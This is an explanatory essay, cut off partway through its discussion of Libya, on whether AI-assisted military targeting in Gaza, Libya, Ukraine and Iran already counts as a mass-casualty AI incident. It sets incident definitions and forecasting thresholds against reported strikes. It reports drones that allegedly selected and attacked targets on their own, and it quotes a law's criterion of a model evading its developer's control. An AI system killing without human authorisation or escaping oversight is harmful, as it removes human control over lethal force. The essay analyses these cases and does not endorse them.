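# Does AI-assisted military targeting already count as a mass-casualty AI incident?

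## What counts as an AI incident, and how the 100-death line is drawn

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to search surveillance data, propose targets and steer weapons. Some attacks involving these systems have killed many people. In the broadest usage, an AI incident is an event in which the development, use or failure of an AI system leads to harm. A mass-casualty incident must also reach a minimum number of deaths, set at 100 in several forecasting questions. People who accept these facts and definitions still disagree about whether AI-assisted attacks in Gaza, Libya, Ukraine or Iran already qualify.

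The disagreement is partly about facts that armies keep secret and partly about what to count. No consensus definition of an AI "incident" had emerged by July 2025, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). The editors of the AI Incident Database, a public archive of harms involving AI, contrast their field with aviation, which has clear definitions. They accept or reject reports using a set of rules that grows over time. Forecasters also lack a clear definition. When the forecasting group Samotsvety (2024) estimated the odds of various disasters, one forecaster was "not sure whether AI-caused wars count" in the AI category.

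How many people died, what the AI contributed, and whether a human decision excludes the event as an AI incident are separate questions. A high death toll doesn't show that software mattered, and software may have mattered even if an officer signed the strike order.

### From sensor data to strike

Militaries call the sequence of steps leading to an attack a kill chain. *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an explainer by Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm in war, uses an invented case to explain a simplified version.

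The chain begins with collection, in which algorithms scan satellite images for changes and in one month flag twelve sites, including a disused community centre. In the identification stage, a phone enters the area, software translates an intercepted text message, and the system matches the phone to a 30-year-old man. It then uses his calls, social media contacts and movements to score him from one to ten on how likely he is to belong to the enemy army. He scores seven, and the system classifies everyone at seven or above as an enemy member, which amounts to nominating him as a target. The analyst responsible for approval has three minutes to review the evidence, skips part of it and confirms the score. Commanders send a surveillance drone, whose image recognition labels four people loading trucks as military-aged males, and the analyst urges a strike. The last steps are the attack and an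 assessment of its results.

Because the case is fictional, it shows where software can enter a decision, but not how often it misleads people. It also shows why human approval is less conclusive than it seems. The analyst formally decides, but relies on a translation nobody checked and a score nobody had time to analyze. A three-minute limit encourages automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The Global Challenges Foundation (2025) makes the related argument that authority can pass from people to machines without anyone quite choosing this.

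Military AI systems differ in what they leave to a person:

- A decision-support system gathers data and recommends targets or actions, and a person decides. Lavender, which Israel used in Gaza, belongs here.
- Terminal guidance steers a drone through the last stretch to a target, usually one that an operator has picked.
- An autonomous weapon, once someone activates it, selects and attacks targets without further human choice.

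Terminal guidance software may steer a weapon at the moment of impact without having affected who was targeted. A decision-support system can influence the choice of target even though it plays no part in carrying out the strike. A rule that counts only autonomy at the moment of attack will therefore leave out decision-support systems.

### Definitions written for incident reporting

The broadest definition comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy states. Its paper *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an "event, circumstance or series of events" in which "the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems" leads, "directly or indirectly", to harm. The listed harms are injury or damage to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations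 of human rights or of legal protections, and harm to property, communities or the environment. A *serious* AI incident is defined the same way but with graver harms, the first of which is "the death of a person". An AI *disaster* is a serious incident that "disrupts the functioning of a community or a society" and may test or exceed its capacity to cope.

None of the three definitions specifies a death toll. A single death is enough to make an incident serious, while a disaster is defined by the strain on a community. An attack that killed 100 people would therefore certainly be a serious incident and might also be a disaster.

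Software that recommends targets fits easily within this scheme. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* uses a definition of an AI system that lists recommendations among its outputs. On the OECD's reporting form, described in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025), the person filing a report states how the AI relates to the event. The options include "direct cause" and, for a secondary role, "contributing factor". The form also offers overreliance, with the example of a doctor who accepts a wrong treatment from a diagnostic tool, and operator error, where someone misreads a system's recommendations. If a targeting officer accepted a wrong recommendation as the doctor did, the event would still be an AI incident. The form also has a box for systems with no autonomy of action, and it lists national defence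 among the critical functions that an incident may involve.

The definitions do not exclude military uses of AI either. The OECD's monitor, which tracks incidents through news reports, classified the OECD's *Global Surge in AI-Powered Autonomous Military Vehicles Raises Future Risk Concerns* (2026) as a hazard, meaning something that could plausibly lead to an incident. The stated reason was that no harm had yet occurred, not that the vehicles were military. This is weak evidence of the OECD's own view, because language models classify the monitor's entries.

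The problem with such a wide definition is that it includes weapons that work as intended. If "use" leading to "injury or harm" is enough, then a lawful strike on soldiers with an AI-guided missile is an AI incident, and most modern wars will produce such incidents daily. Perset and Aranda want common terms so that countries can learn from failures and "prevent repeats", a purpose that suits accidents better than intended killings. But they explicitly include intentional misuse, and the text makes no exception for intended harm, so the wording favors the wide reading.

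*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an AI incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event" affecting people, property or the environment "where an AI system is implicated". A system is implicated if it played an important role in the chain of events, even if it was not the sole or dominant cause. A harmful recommendation or malicious use can be enough. But editors must exclude an event if the harm would probably have occurred "in substantially the same way" without the system.

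The database records public allegations without determining whether they are true. An entry about a military strike shows that a source made a credible enough claim and that an editor decided it fit the definition, but it doesn't establish that AI killed anyone.

### What two laws leave out

Article 3 of the European Union's AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to a death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations under EU law. Perset and Aranda aligned their definition of a "serious AI incident" with the draft definition then under negotiation. If causation were the only test, the Act would cover much military targeting.

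Article 2 of the EU AI Act excludes systems that people market or use "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The Act therefore does not cover a purpose-built targeting system, however many people die, but it does cover the civilian uses of a commercial model that an army also uses. According to the preamble, national security remains the responsibility of member states, and international law is the better framework for regulating lethal force. The exclusion leaves military systems to other law and does not imply that AI plays no causal part in war.

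California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the developers of the most capable AI models, defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committed, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evaded its developer's or user's control. The law exempts lawful activity by the federal government. A strike that an American officer reviewed and approved would normally fall outside the definition because it had meaningful human oversight. If no human had meaningfully reviewed the strike, whether it counted could depend on whether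 it was lawful.

### How forecasting questions draw the line

Forecasting questions have to define in advance what would count, so their criteria are often more precise than the official ones. The closest match to the 100-death threshold is *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses or 100 lost lives?* on Manifold, a site where users bet play money. Each death counts as $10 million in losses, so 100 deaths would meet the threshold, as would 60 deaths plus $400 million of other damage. The incident must result directly from the AI's decisions, actions or output, and it must be one that would not have happened without the AI. Damage from separate incidents cannot be combined. The system must also be "sufficiently advanced", which rules out simple narrow-purpose models such as speech recognition.

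One example that would qualify is a strike by AI-led military hardware that was "unintended by its operators" and would not have happened under manual direction. Incidents in war can therefore count, but ordinary AI-assisted targeting, in which commanders order the strike they meant to order, doesn't match this example. An image classifier that mislabels a building might also be too narrow a system to qualify, even if it caused the whole disaster.

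Other questions focus on whether the AI malfunctioned or was at fault. One on Metaculus, another forecasting site, asks about an event "precipitated by AI malfunction" that causes at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A targeting system working as designed would not meet that wording. For Manifold's *Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage*, the AI must be the primary cause, which roughly means legally or morally at fault, and the harm must occur within three days. Manifold's *Does an AI disaster kill at least 10,000,000 people before 2040?* belongs to a series that includes a 100-death version. It counts deaths from the same AI problem over a period of months, but excludes those caused by an AI correctly following authorised human orders.

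Some forecasting questions exclude war more directly. Manifold's *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause at least 1 million deaths?* excludes deaths from human decisions in which AI is only a tool or assistant, such as in war. It also excludes cases where operators knew the risks and ignored them. Metaculus user Wombat put the exclusion in the title of *Will "slaughterbots" kill at least 50 people outside a military conflict by 2035?* But Manifold's *Will AI be blamed for ≥1,000 deaths by end of 2035?* explicitly includes weapons and counts deliberate killing. It requires an official report or a major news organisation to identify AI as a primary cause of the deaths, which must occur in one incident or a clearly linked chain.

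The most recent large survey on the subject does not exclude war. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports forecasts from Wave 9 of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel on whether an AI-driven event will cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance, the median superforecaster 70% and the general public 35%. Experts and superforecasters gave even odds that such an event, if it happened, would come in 2035 or earlier. They most often expected it to arise from errors in critical infrastructure and from cyberattacks, followed by autonomous or AI-assisted military systems.

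The panel answered between 19 May and 10 June 2026, after years of AI-assisted bombing in Gaza and about eleven weeks after the strike on the school in Minab. If most members had thought such attacks already fit the description, 62% would be an oddly low figure for the next 25 years. They may have taken "AI-driven" to mean more than AI-assisted.

The 100-death line is arbitrary, though it matches a boundary in one expert survey. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) graded 1 to 99 casualties as "substantial" and put higher tolls, up to a million deaths, in the class above.

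### Five tests

Definitions of an AI incident differ mainly on five points, and most widely on how much the AI must have contributed. Under a *contribution standard*, an event counts if AI contributed to the harm, even if a person made the final decision, while under a *counterfactual test* it counts only if the harm would not have happened without the AI. The AI Incident Database's definition falls between the two, combining a modest requirement for the AI's role with a loose counterfactual test.

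The rules also differ on whether intended harm counts and on whether deaths may be added up across events, which the *single-event rule* forbids. The remaining questions are whether dead combatants count alongside civilians and what kind of AI qualifies.

| Rule | AI's contribution | Intended harm | Adding up deaths | Combatants | Kind of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD incident (Perset and Aranda) | Direct or indirect | Counts | A series of events can count | Not stated | Any, including systems that only recommend |
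| AI Incident Database (Atherton and McGregor) | Important role, plus a loose counterfactual check | Counts | A bounded campaign can be one incident | Not stated | Any |
| EU AI Act, serious incident | Direct or indirect | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Exclusively military systems excluded |
| California SB 53 | Material contribution | Can count; lawful federal activity excluded | Single incident | Not stated | Frontier models |
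| Manifold, $1b or 100 lives | Direct, and necessary | Military example is an unintended strike | Single event | Not stated | Advanced; simple narrow models excluded |
| Manifold, rogue AI | More than a tool | AI's actions must be unexpected | Within 365 days | Not stated; war with AI as a tool excluded | Not stated |
| Manifold, 1,000 deaths | Primary cause | Counts | Linked chain can count | Not stated | Any deployed system |

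The combatants column is nearly empty because few definitions specify whether combatants count. Read literally, "a person" or "people" includes soldiers, so a campaign against an army would pass 100 deaths quickly. Anyone who wants to count only civilians has to add that condition.

The counterfactual test and the single-event rule also interact. Suppose an army's analysts can find five targets a week by hand and fifty with software, and each strike kills ten people. A defender of the system can fairly say of any one strike that analysts might have found the target anyway, but not of the whole week, because 45 of the strikes and 450 of the deaths would not have happened that week without the software. Under the single-event rule, however, the largest event has only ten deaths. A rule that combines the two tests can count an error that kills many people at once, but it will rarely count the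 deaths that result from finding more targets faster, which is mainly what militaries want the software to do.

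## The view that it already counts: Lavender and the Gospel in Gaza

Israel's bombing of Gaza after the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023 is the closest real case to an army using software to find fifty targets a week instead of finding five by hand. It is also the strongest case for the view that a mass-casualty AI incident has already happened. On this view, the army used AI to find far more people and buildings to bomb than its analysts could have found unaided, officers approved many of those targets in seconds, and the strikes killed thousands.

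Ben Daniel (2026) makes the argument most forcefully in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, an essay in the Israeli-Palestinian publication +972 Magazine. Ben Daniel argues that Israel's leaders intended mass killing from the start, and that "what AI supplied was the means". The essay begins with a newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting two days into the war, at which Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why the air force had struck 1,500 targets and not 5,000. The chief of staff answered that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets. By 10 November, the army said it had attacked 15,000.

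Gaza's Health Ministry had recorded more than 72,000 deaths by February 2026, and Israeli military officials had reportedly accepted a figure of about 70,000 a month earlier. AI would have had to contribute to only about one in 700 of those deaths to meet the 100-death threshold, so the harder question for this argument is what the software did.

### How the systems worked

The Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew) recommended buildings as targets. +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’* (2023) drew on seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence community. They described software that processed more data than thousands of officers could and recommended places to bomb, including the private homes of suspected Hamas and Islamic Jihad members. Each target file gave the number of civilians an attack was likely to kill, and a person reviewed the target briefly before the strike.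 The army acknowledged the system in November 2023 and said it produced targets "at a fast pace". Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said the army had at times produced 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that its AI-based targeting division produced 100 a day during the May 2021 war.

Lavender was software that nominated people as targets. Abraham (2024), in *‘Lavender’*, gave the first public account of it, based on six unnamed intelligence officers who had used AI to generate targets during the war. Engineers gave the software data on known Hamas and Islamic Jihad members. It learned which features those members had in common, searched for the same features across most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents, and gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. In a book, the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, wrote that such a machine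 could use features like being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phones every few months.

Woodcock and Rehak (2026), in the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, identify Lavender's method as positive-unlabeled learning. The software learns from a small group of people labelled as militants and a very large group with no label, with no confirmed civilians in the data. The score measures how closely someone resembles the labelled group, so it depends heavily on whom the engineers put in that group. One of Abraham's sources, who had worked with the team that trained Lavender, said the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry. That would have raised the scores of people who communicated like civil defence workers.

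Officers turned the scores into a list by choosing a cut-off. Everyone above it became a potential target, and on days when targets ran short the officers lowered it, according to a senior officer whom Abraham calls B. The list's length kept changing, and the well-known figure of 37,000 marked people was its peak. Some later accounts present that figure as a minimum. Andersin (2025), in *The Use of the 'Lavender' in Gaza and the Law of Targeting*, writes "at least" 37,000 where Abraham wrote "as many as".

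Another program, "Where's Daddy?", tracked people on the list and alerted an officer when one of them entered the family home. The air force then usually bombed the house at night. For junior targets it used unguided bombs, which are cheap and can bring down a whole building on everyone inside.

### What the officers said about review and permitted deaths

About two weeks into the war, analysts manually checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had marked. They judged that 90% were affiliated with Hamas, and the army then let officers adopt the list without examining the intelligence behind it. B. spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man, since the armed groups have no women members. "I had zero added value as a human", B. said. The 20-second check could not catch a mistake B. called common, where a militant had given his phone to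 a son, a brother or a stranger.

The army also fixed in advance how many civilians a strike was allowed to kill. For a junior militant, one officer said the limit was 15 and another said 20. B. said the limit later fell to five and then rose again. For a senior commander, the army several times approved more than 100 civilian deaths.

Some of these claims rest on fewer than six witnesses. The Guardian's *'The machine did it coldly'* (2024) attributes the 37,000 figure to four of the officers and the limit of 15 or 20 civilians to two. Only B. gave the figure of 20 seconds. The Guardian worked from the same testimony, which Abraham had shared before publication, so its report does not independently confirm the claims.

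The officers also disagree about timing. One, E., said that mass strikes on junior militants took place only in the first week or two and stopped mainly to save bombs. If so, most of those strikes came before the army let officers adopt Lavender's list automatically. The strongest version of the view depends on another source, who said that everyone on the list went into the tracking software a few weeks later, around the time of the ground invasion.

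### From 37,000 names to a number of deaths

If 10% of 37,000 people were wrongly marked, that is 3,700 people. If 100 of them (2.7%) were killed, that would reach the threshold, even without counting relatives or neighbours.

The error rate may have been higher than 10%. That figure came from one sample, and a lower cut-off includes people who resemble known militants less closely. B. said that when the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the machine began to bring up police and civil defence workers. The Guardian cites pre-war American and Israeli estimates of 25,000 to 30,000 members in Hamas's military wing. Even if all 30,000 were on the list, the other 7,000 people, or 19% of the list, did not belong to that wing, though some may have been in Islamic Jihad. A former British officer with Israeli military connections told The National, in *Data-driven deaths* (2025), that targeting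 officers were apparently content with a probability of 80%.

None of this gives a death toll. Nobody outside the army knows how many of the 37,000 were struck, how many of those strikes killed the intended person, or how many bystanders died. The army may not know either. In a separate case, US Central Command told Airwars it had "no way of knowing" whether one of its strikes was among 85 reportedly targeted with AI.

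A contribution standard makes the threshold much easier to reach because it counts deaths in strikes that began with a machine's recommendation even when the software was right, including the deaths of a correctly identified militant's family. One officer told Abraham that a typical house held one Hamas member and ten civilians. At eleven deaths a house, ten such strikes would reach the threshold, and another officer reported personally authorising strikes on "hundreds" of homes of people Lavender had marked. If that testimony is even roughly accurate, strikes that started with Lavender killed well over 100 people.

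The counterfactual test is harder, because the army changed its rules while expanding its use of software. Before 7 October, it bombed only senior commanders in their homes. Afterwards, every member of Hamas's military wing became a target, and the permitted number of civilian deaths rose. In +972 Magazine's 2023 report, intelligence sources recalled that the air force had run out of worthwhile targets after ten days of the 2021 war, when the AI-based division was already producing 100 a day. In 2023 it struck about 430 targets a day for 35 days. Faster software alone does not explain that difference, and many relatives of targets died because officers had decided that their deaths were acceptable.

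But the new policy required a list of junior members, and B. said that Israel had not routinely tracked them before the war. Without Lavender or something like it, the army could not have located tens of thousands of them in a few weeks. Both the policy and the software were therefore necessary, and strikes on people the army would not otherwise have identified pass the counterfactual test.

It is less certain that fewer people would have died overall without Lavender, because the air force might have dropped as many bombs on different people. In the exchange that Ben Daniel recounts, Netanyahu went on to say, "I don't care about targets. Bring down buildings." In the first five days, half of the army's targets were what it called "power targets", such as high-rises and public buildings. Former intelligence officers said the army bombed these largely to put pressure on civilians. One former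 official said that it was always possible to find something of Hamas in a high-rise.

### The army's reply

The Israeli army rejected the central claims. In a statement The Guardian published as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it described Lavender as "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources", not a list of people eligible for attack. It denied using AI to identify terrorist operatives or to predict whether someone was one. It said its directives required analysts to examine each target independently and commanders to weigh the expected civilian harm of each strike. It also said that most of its munitions were precision-guided and denied any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

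The army's denial of prediction is hard to reconcile with what one of its officers said a year earlier. Abraham obtained footage of a 2023 lecture in which the head of Unit 8200's AI centre described a system that found "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold", the officer said, adding that humans made the decisions. A separate newspaper investigation, carried by the NZ Herald, also describes Lavender as giving each person a percentage score. But it reports that recommendations had to pass an analyst's vetting before a senior officer added them to the target bank, which supports part of the army's account.

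In *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), war crimes researcher Elliott suggests that the army correctly describes what the tools were designed for and how targeting was supposed to work, while the officers describe what happened under pressure. Both sides agree that a person approved the strikes. To test whether that person had time to think, Elliott takes the army's announcement of 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour, and guesses that about ten military lawyers were on duty at once, which allows roughly 17 minutes of a lawyer's time for each target. That is little time to judge whether a house full of people may lawfully be destroyed, but it is fifty times B.'s 20 seconds, so the estimate is better evidence of hasty review than of approval without real review.

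In a comment under the article, a former military lawyer named Cox objected that not every target file needs a lawyer, that intelligence and operations staff normally work together, and that unnamed sources should be treated with more caution. Cox thought it equally reasonable to read the facts as an army using technology to follow the law better. Elliott replied that Israel had no troops in Gaza that first week, so few of the targets could have been urgent.

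*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a 2024 commentary by Noah Sylvia for the British defence think tank RUSI, is more cautious about the facts. Sylvia notes that nobody can fully check the claims unless the army opens its systems to inspection, but concludes from the number of targets that the army used AI to expand and speed up targeting rather than refine it. Sylvia adds that a tool that only collated intelligence on suspected militants would still reasonably count as a decision-support system. Lavender therefore fits the wide definitions of an AI incident even if the army's description is accurate. That description would matter more under a counterfactual test, because analysts who investigated each person independently might have picked the same targets without Lavender.

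### What later reporting adds

Much of the later evidence comes from the same journalist, Yuval Abraham. In June 2025 +972 Magazine published his report that the army was declaring neighbourhoods empty of residents using an algorithm it knew to be inaccurate, and that strikes on those areas had killed hundreds of civilians in the preceding weeks. This may fit the ordinary idea of an AI failure better than Lavender does, since people were killed in places the algorithm wrongly showed as empty. Abraham also took part in the investigation behind Common Dreams' *Classified IDF Intel Reveals 83% of Palestinians Killed in Gaza Are Civilians* (2025), which covers the first 19 months of the war. The figure makes it unlikely that counting only civilians would keep the total below 100, but it does not separate strikes that used AI from those that didn't. Abraham and Rachel Szor's 2026 documentary *Naza*,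 named after the Hebrew acronym for collateral damage, adds testimony from soldiers.

The most useful independent evidence is *Israel's A.I. Experiments in Gaza War Raise Ethical Concerns* (Frenkel and Odenheimer, 2025), a New York Times article based on interviews with nine American and Israeli security officials. In its main case, as summarised in Ynet's *How IDF's Unit 8200 leverages AI to enhance targeted strikes, locate hostages*, Israel intercepted the calls of Ibrahim Biari, a Hamas commander, and used an AI audio tool to locate him. An airstrike on 31 October 2023 killed Biari and about 50 other militants. Human rights organisations later reported more than 125 civilian deaths, though Ynet's phrase "during this period" leaves it unclear whether all of them died in that strike.

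### One campaign or thousands of strikes

The single-event rule is the part of the definition that matters most for Gaza. The strikes most clearly linked to Lavender were on the homes of junior militants, with a limit of 15 or 20 civilians for each target, so a strike that kept to the limit would have killed far fewer than 100 people. A few strikes may have killed more than 100, but most of these have no reported link to an AI system.

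| Strike (2023) | Target | Reported deaths | Reported role of AI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Al-Bureij camp, 17 October | Ayman Nofal, brigade commander | About 300 civilian deaths authorised; about 50 bodies recovered on the first day | None named | Abraham |
| Al-Taj building, 25 October | Not stated | About 120 people buried | None named | +972 Magazine |
| Al-Mohandseen building, 31 October | Not stated | Over 150, by journalists' estimate | None named | +972 Magazine |
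| Strike on Biari, 31 October | Ibrahim Biari, commander | About 50 militants; over 125 civilians, perhaps not all in this strike | Audio tool located the target | Ynet |
| Shuja'iya, 2 December | Wisam Farhat, battalion commander | Over 100 civilian deaths expected; dozens confirmed and hundreds buried | None named | Abraham |

The strike on Biari is therefore the best candidate in Gaza for a single AI incident with 100 deaths. If combatants count, it reaches that number only if it caused about 50 of the reported civilian deaths. If the army could not have found Biari without the audio tool, the strike would also pass the counterfactual test. It would still fail any rule that requires a malfunction, because the tool apparently worked and the civilians died because the army chose to bomb where it had found him.

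Defenders of the wider view reply that a single strike is the wrong unit to count. Ben Daniel observes that the laws of war are applied to one attack at a time, and that this reveals almost nothing about the overall result once an army produces targets by the thousand. The point has force because Lavender mainly affected the number of strikes, which can't be judged from any one of them. But a campaign has no clear boundaries. If every strike in a war counts as part of one event because the same software helped to plan them, almost any long war fought with such software will pass 100 deaths, and the threshold will no longer distinguish a disaster from a war.

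### How incident trackers have classified military cases

The two main public trackers both list Gaza as an AI incident. Entry 672 in the AI Incident Database covers Lavender, the Gospel, "Where's Daddy?" and an unnamed model for estimating civilian deaths. Editors wrote that the systems "may have contributed to strikes associated with high civilian casualties" and that the degree of human oversight remains disputed. The entry is dated 3 April 2024, the day +972 Magazine published its report on Lavender. It records allegations about a campaign, and its description does not identify a particular strike or give a death toll.

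Entry 121 concerns the Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone, which forces backed by the government in Tripoli allegedly used against retreating fighters in Libya. The database lists "Libyan soldiers" as the people harmed, so its editors accept combatants as victims even though their definition doesn't mention them. One attached news report quotes specialists who doubted that the drone had caused any casualties and said it was unclear whether it had operated autonomously.

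Of these three entries, only entry 1492, on the school in Minab, gives a death toll above 100 for one attack. It reports at least 150 civilians killed. The editors' title calls the targeting system "purportedly AI-enabled" and says it was "reportedly implicated". An automatic classification lists AI as the main cause and a lack of capability or robustness as the type of risk. But one of the two attached articles has a headline saying that AI "got the blame" for the bombing and that the truth is "far more worrying". Anyone who counted incidents by their automatic labels would record Minab as an AI failure, which that article disputes.

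The OECD's monitor classifies the Gaza strikes as an AI incident. Its explanation for one of the articles listed in that entry calls AI's role pivotal "even if the claim is disputed". The monitor puts the civilian death toll at Minab at more than 175. Its explanation there is that "although humans make final decisions", AI contributed directly to the harm by speeding up those decisions and supplying information for them. This is a plain application of the contribution standard. The monitor applies the same label to a Russian drone strike that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026, in which the drone reportedly chose its own target. The label does not depend on how many people died or whether a person made the decision.

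Software writes these explanations, and each page carries a warning not to report its contents as the official views of the OECD or its members. The explanations largely treat press reports as accurate. Several articles in the Gaza entry concern an allegation that Israel used WhatsApp data for targeting. The software classified one of them as an incident, even though it noted a denial by WhatsApp's owner, Meta, and a lack of direct proof. In another entry, on a test in which a Kargu drone destroyed an armoured vehicle, the software wrote that the drone's deployment showed "direct harm to property". Like an entry in the AI Incident Database, a listing here records that AI was reportedly involved and does not prove that it caused the harm.

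## The view that human command rules it out, and the test of autonomous drones

The incident trackers apply their label whether or not a person approved the attack. The opposing view is that human approval rules the label out, because the officer who orders a strike is responsible for it and the software used is a tool, like a map or a radar.

Manifold's question on rogue AI reflects this view by excluding deaths from human decisions in which AI was only a tool. Gerald Mako, who researches military AI, makes a similar distinction in Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026). Mako writes that under current American plans, AI may help to detect, identify or rank targets, but a person keeps authority over the decision to attack. Commanders remain legally responsible for the systems they use. The American drone maker Shield AI uses similar language in *Powered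 by Hivemind*, describing a test in which its software coordinated several Hornet attack drones and replanned a route in flight, while "the decision to engage the target remained with the operator".

The argument is convincing when the operator has watched the target, knows what it is and has time to refuse. It is much weaker when approval takes 20 seconds, as one officer said it did with Lavender, because the person then adds little to the software's recommendation.

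Automation bias further weakens human review, even without a time limit. The more often a system is right, the more its users trust it and the less they look for errors. If nine in ten recommendations are correct, an officer who approves all of them will get no warning about the one that is wrong. The bias can also lead an operator to overlook a family on the screen because the software hasn't marked anyone there.

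Drone operators face the same problem. The Bumblebee is an American drone sent to Ukraine in large numbers. Its AI identifies targets "which the human operator then chooses from", according to a source close to its maker quoted in *Tens of thousands of Perennial Autonomy's Bumblebee V1 UAVs in Ukraine* (Rozouvan, 2026). In The New York Times' *A.I. Drone May Have Acted on Its Own in Attacking Fighters* (2021), Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher on drone warfare, said a machine might confuse a farmer holding a rake with a soldier holding a gun. If the software has already marked the farmer as a soldier, an operator with a poor video feed may not check whether that is right.

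Still, people remain in command despite automation bias. Someone set the time limit, decided what to check and accepted a known error rate. Hasty approval is evidence that software strongly influenced who died, which is enough under a contribution standard, but it doesn't show that the software, rather than a person, was responsible for the strike.

### Weapons that work as intended

A separate argument is that a deliberate killing is not a failure, so when a missile hits the building the commander chose, there is no accident to investigate. The Metaculus question that requires an "AI malfunction" reflects this reasoning. Ordinary speech does too, since people don't usually call an artillery barrage an "artillery incident".

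The better reply is that a strike can fail even when the weapon works, because the recommendation behind it was wrong. If a militant has given his phone away, as the officer B. said often happened in Gaza, the bomb lands where the officer aimed it and kills the wrong person. A weaker reply is that the OECD and the AI Incident Database define incidents to cover harmful use as well as malfunction, which shows only that two organisations chose a broad definition.

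This reply covers only mistaken strikes. A rule that requires malfunction still excludes the relatives and neighbours whom an army knowingly kills along with the right target.

Some defenders of military AI would also compare its errors with those of people. Rešlová, in *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a teaching case on the website of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), reproduces part of a 2013 UN report by Christof Heyns, then the special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions. Heyns reports the argument that robotic weapons should be measured against the people who would otherwise decide, "which is not always a very high standard". *Ukranian Drones*, a press feature, notes that guided missiles and bombs under human control have often hit the wrong places. On this reasoning, AI is to blame for a disaster only if people without it would have killed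 fewer. Applying this counterfactual test to a death toll requires error rates with and without the software, which armies seldom publish.

### Whether the label excuses commanders or covers too much

Calling a strike an AI incident might give its commander an excuse. Mako's article in Small Wars Journal supports part of this worry, although it concerns autonomous weapons rather than what a strike is called. Once software selects and attacks targets, it becomes less clear whether the engineers, the manufacturer, the commander or the state is responsible. Such weapons may also leave no operator logs or video, which would make violations harder to verify and easier to deny.

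But naming a cause does not clear anyone of blame. Air accident investigators can find both that an instrument misled a pilot and that the airline neglected training. The OECD's reporting form likewise has options for a contributing AI system and for operator error. In Gaza, the Israeli army answered its critics by playing down the software's role. Leaving AI out of the account can also protect commanders, because it hides their decisions to adopt a system, lower its cut-off and shorten the review.

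The objection that the category covers too much is harder to answer. The journalist James Vincent raised a version of it in a 2021 article that Rešlová reproduces. He observed that if a killer robot is any machine that targets combatants without human oversight, then a land mine is one. Asking only whether AI contributed to a strike is an even wider test. According to *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the American think tank CSIS, AI replaces 99% of human labour in extracting intelligence from sound and text. If that counts as contributing, almost any Ukrainian strike that began with an intercepted call is an AI incident.

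As in Gaza, the objection holds against adding up deaths across a whole war. It is weaker against a rule that requires both an important AI role and 100 deaths in one event, because few strikes meet both conditions.

### Counting only weapons that select their own targets

A compromise is to count only autonomous weapons. *Ukranian Drones* quotes Peter Asaro, a philosopher and vice chair of the Stop Killer Robots campaign, describing the capacity to select targets autonomously as a moral line. Asaro is arguing about what armies may do, but the same line also works for deciding which incidents to count. In a 2021 statement that Rešlová reproduces, the ICRC said that the user of an autonomous weapon chooses neither the specific target nor the precise time or place of the attack. The claim that a person was the author of the strike is weakest for these weapons, since that person did not know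 whom or what the weapon would hit.

A test that required only autonomy would still include land mines, which have killed far more than 100 people. It would also include the Harpy, an Israeli weapon developed in the 1980s that can circle for up to nine hours and dive onto any air-defence radar it detects. The compromise therefore has to require AI as well as autonomy. Jack McDonald, a lecturer in war studies at King's College London, told Vincent that the boundary between automated and autonomous has shifted over the decades.

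### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The best-known candidate is the Kargu-2, the small four-rotor drone in the AI Incident Database's Libya entry, which carries an explosive charge. Turkey supplied it to the government in Tripoli for its war against Khalifa Haftar's forces. The evidence is a few sentences in a 548-page report by the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), a group that monitors sanctions for the Security Council.

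The panel wrote that government forces' weapons "hunted down and remotely engaged" supply convoys and Haftar's retreating troops. It attributed the attacks to "unmanned combat aerial vehicles or the lethal autonomous weapons systems", giving as examples the Kargu-2 and "other loitering munitions", which are drones that wait over an area before diving onto a target. Because of the "or", the sentence would be true even if remotely piloted aircraft had carried out every attack.

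According to the next sentence, the government's side had programmed the autonomous weapons to attack "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition". This describes a capability but gives no instance of its use. The weapons may still have had a data link, with an operator using it.

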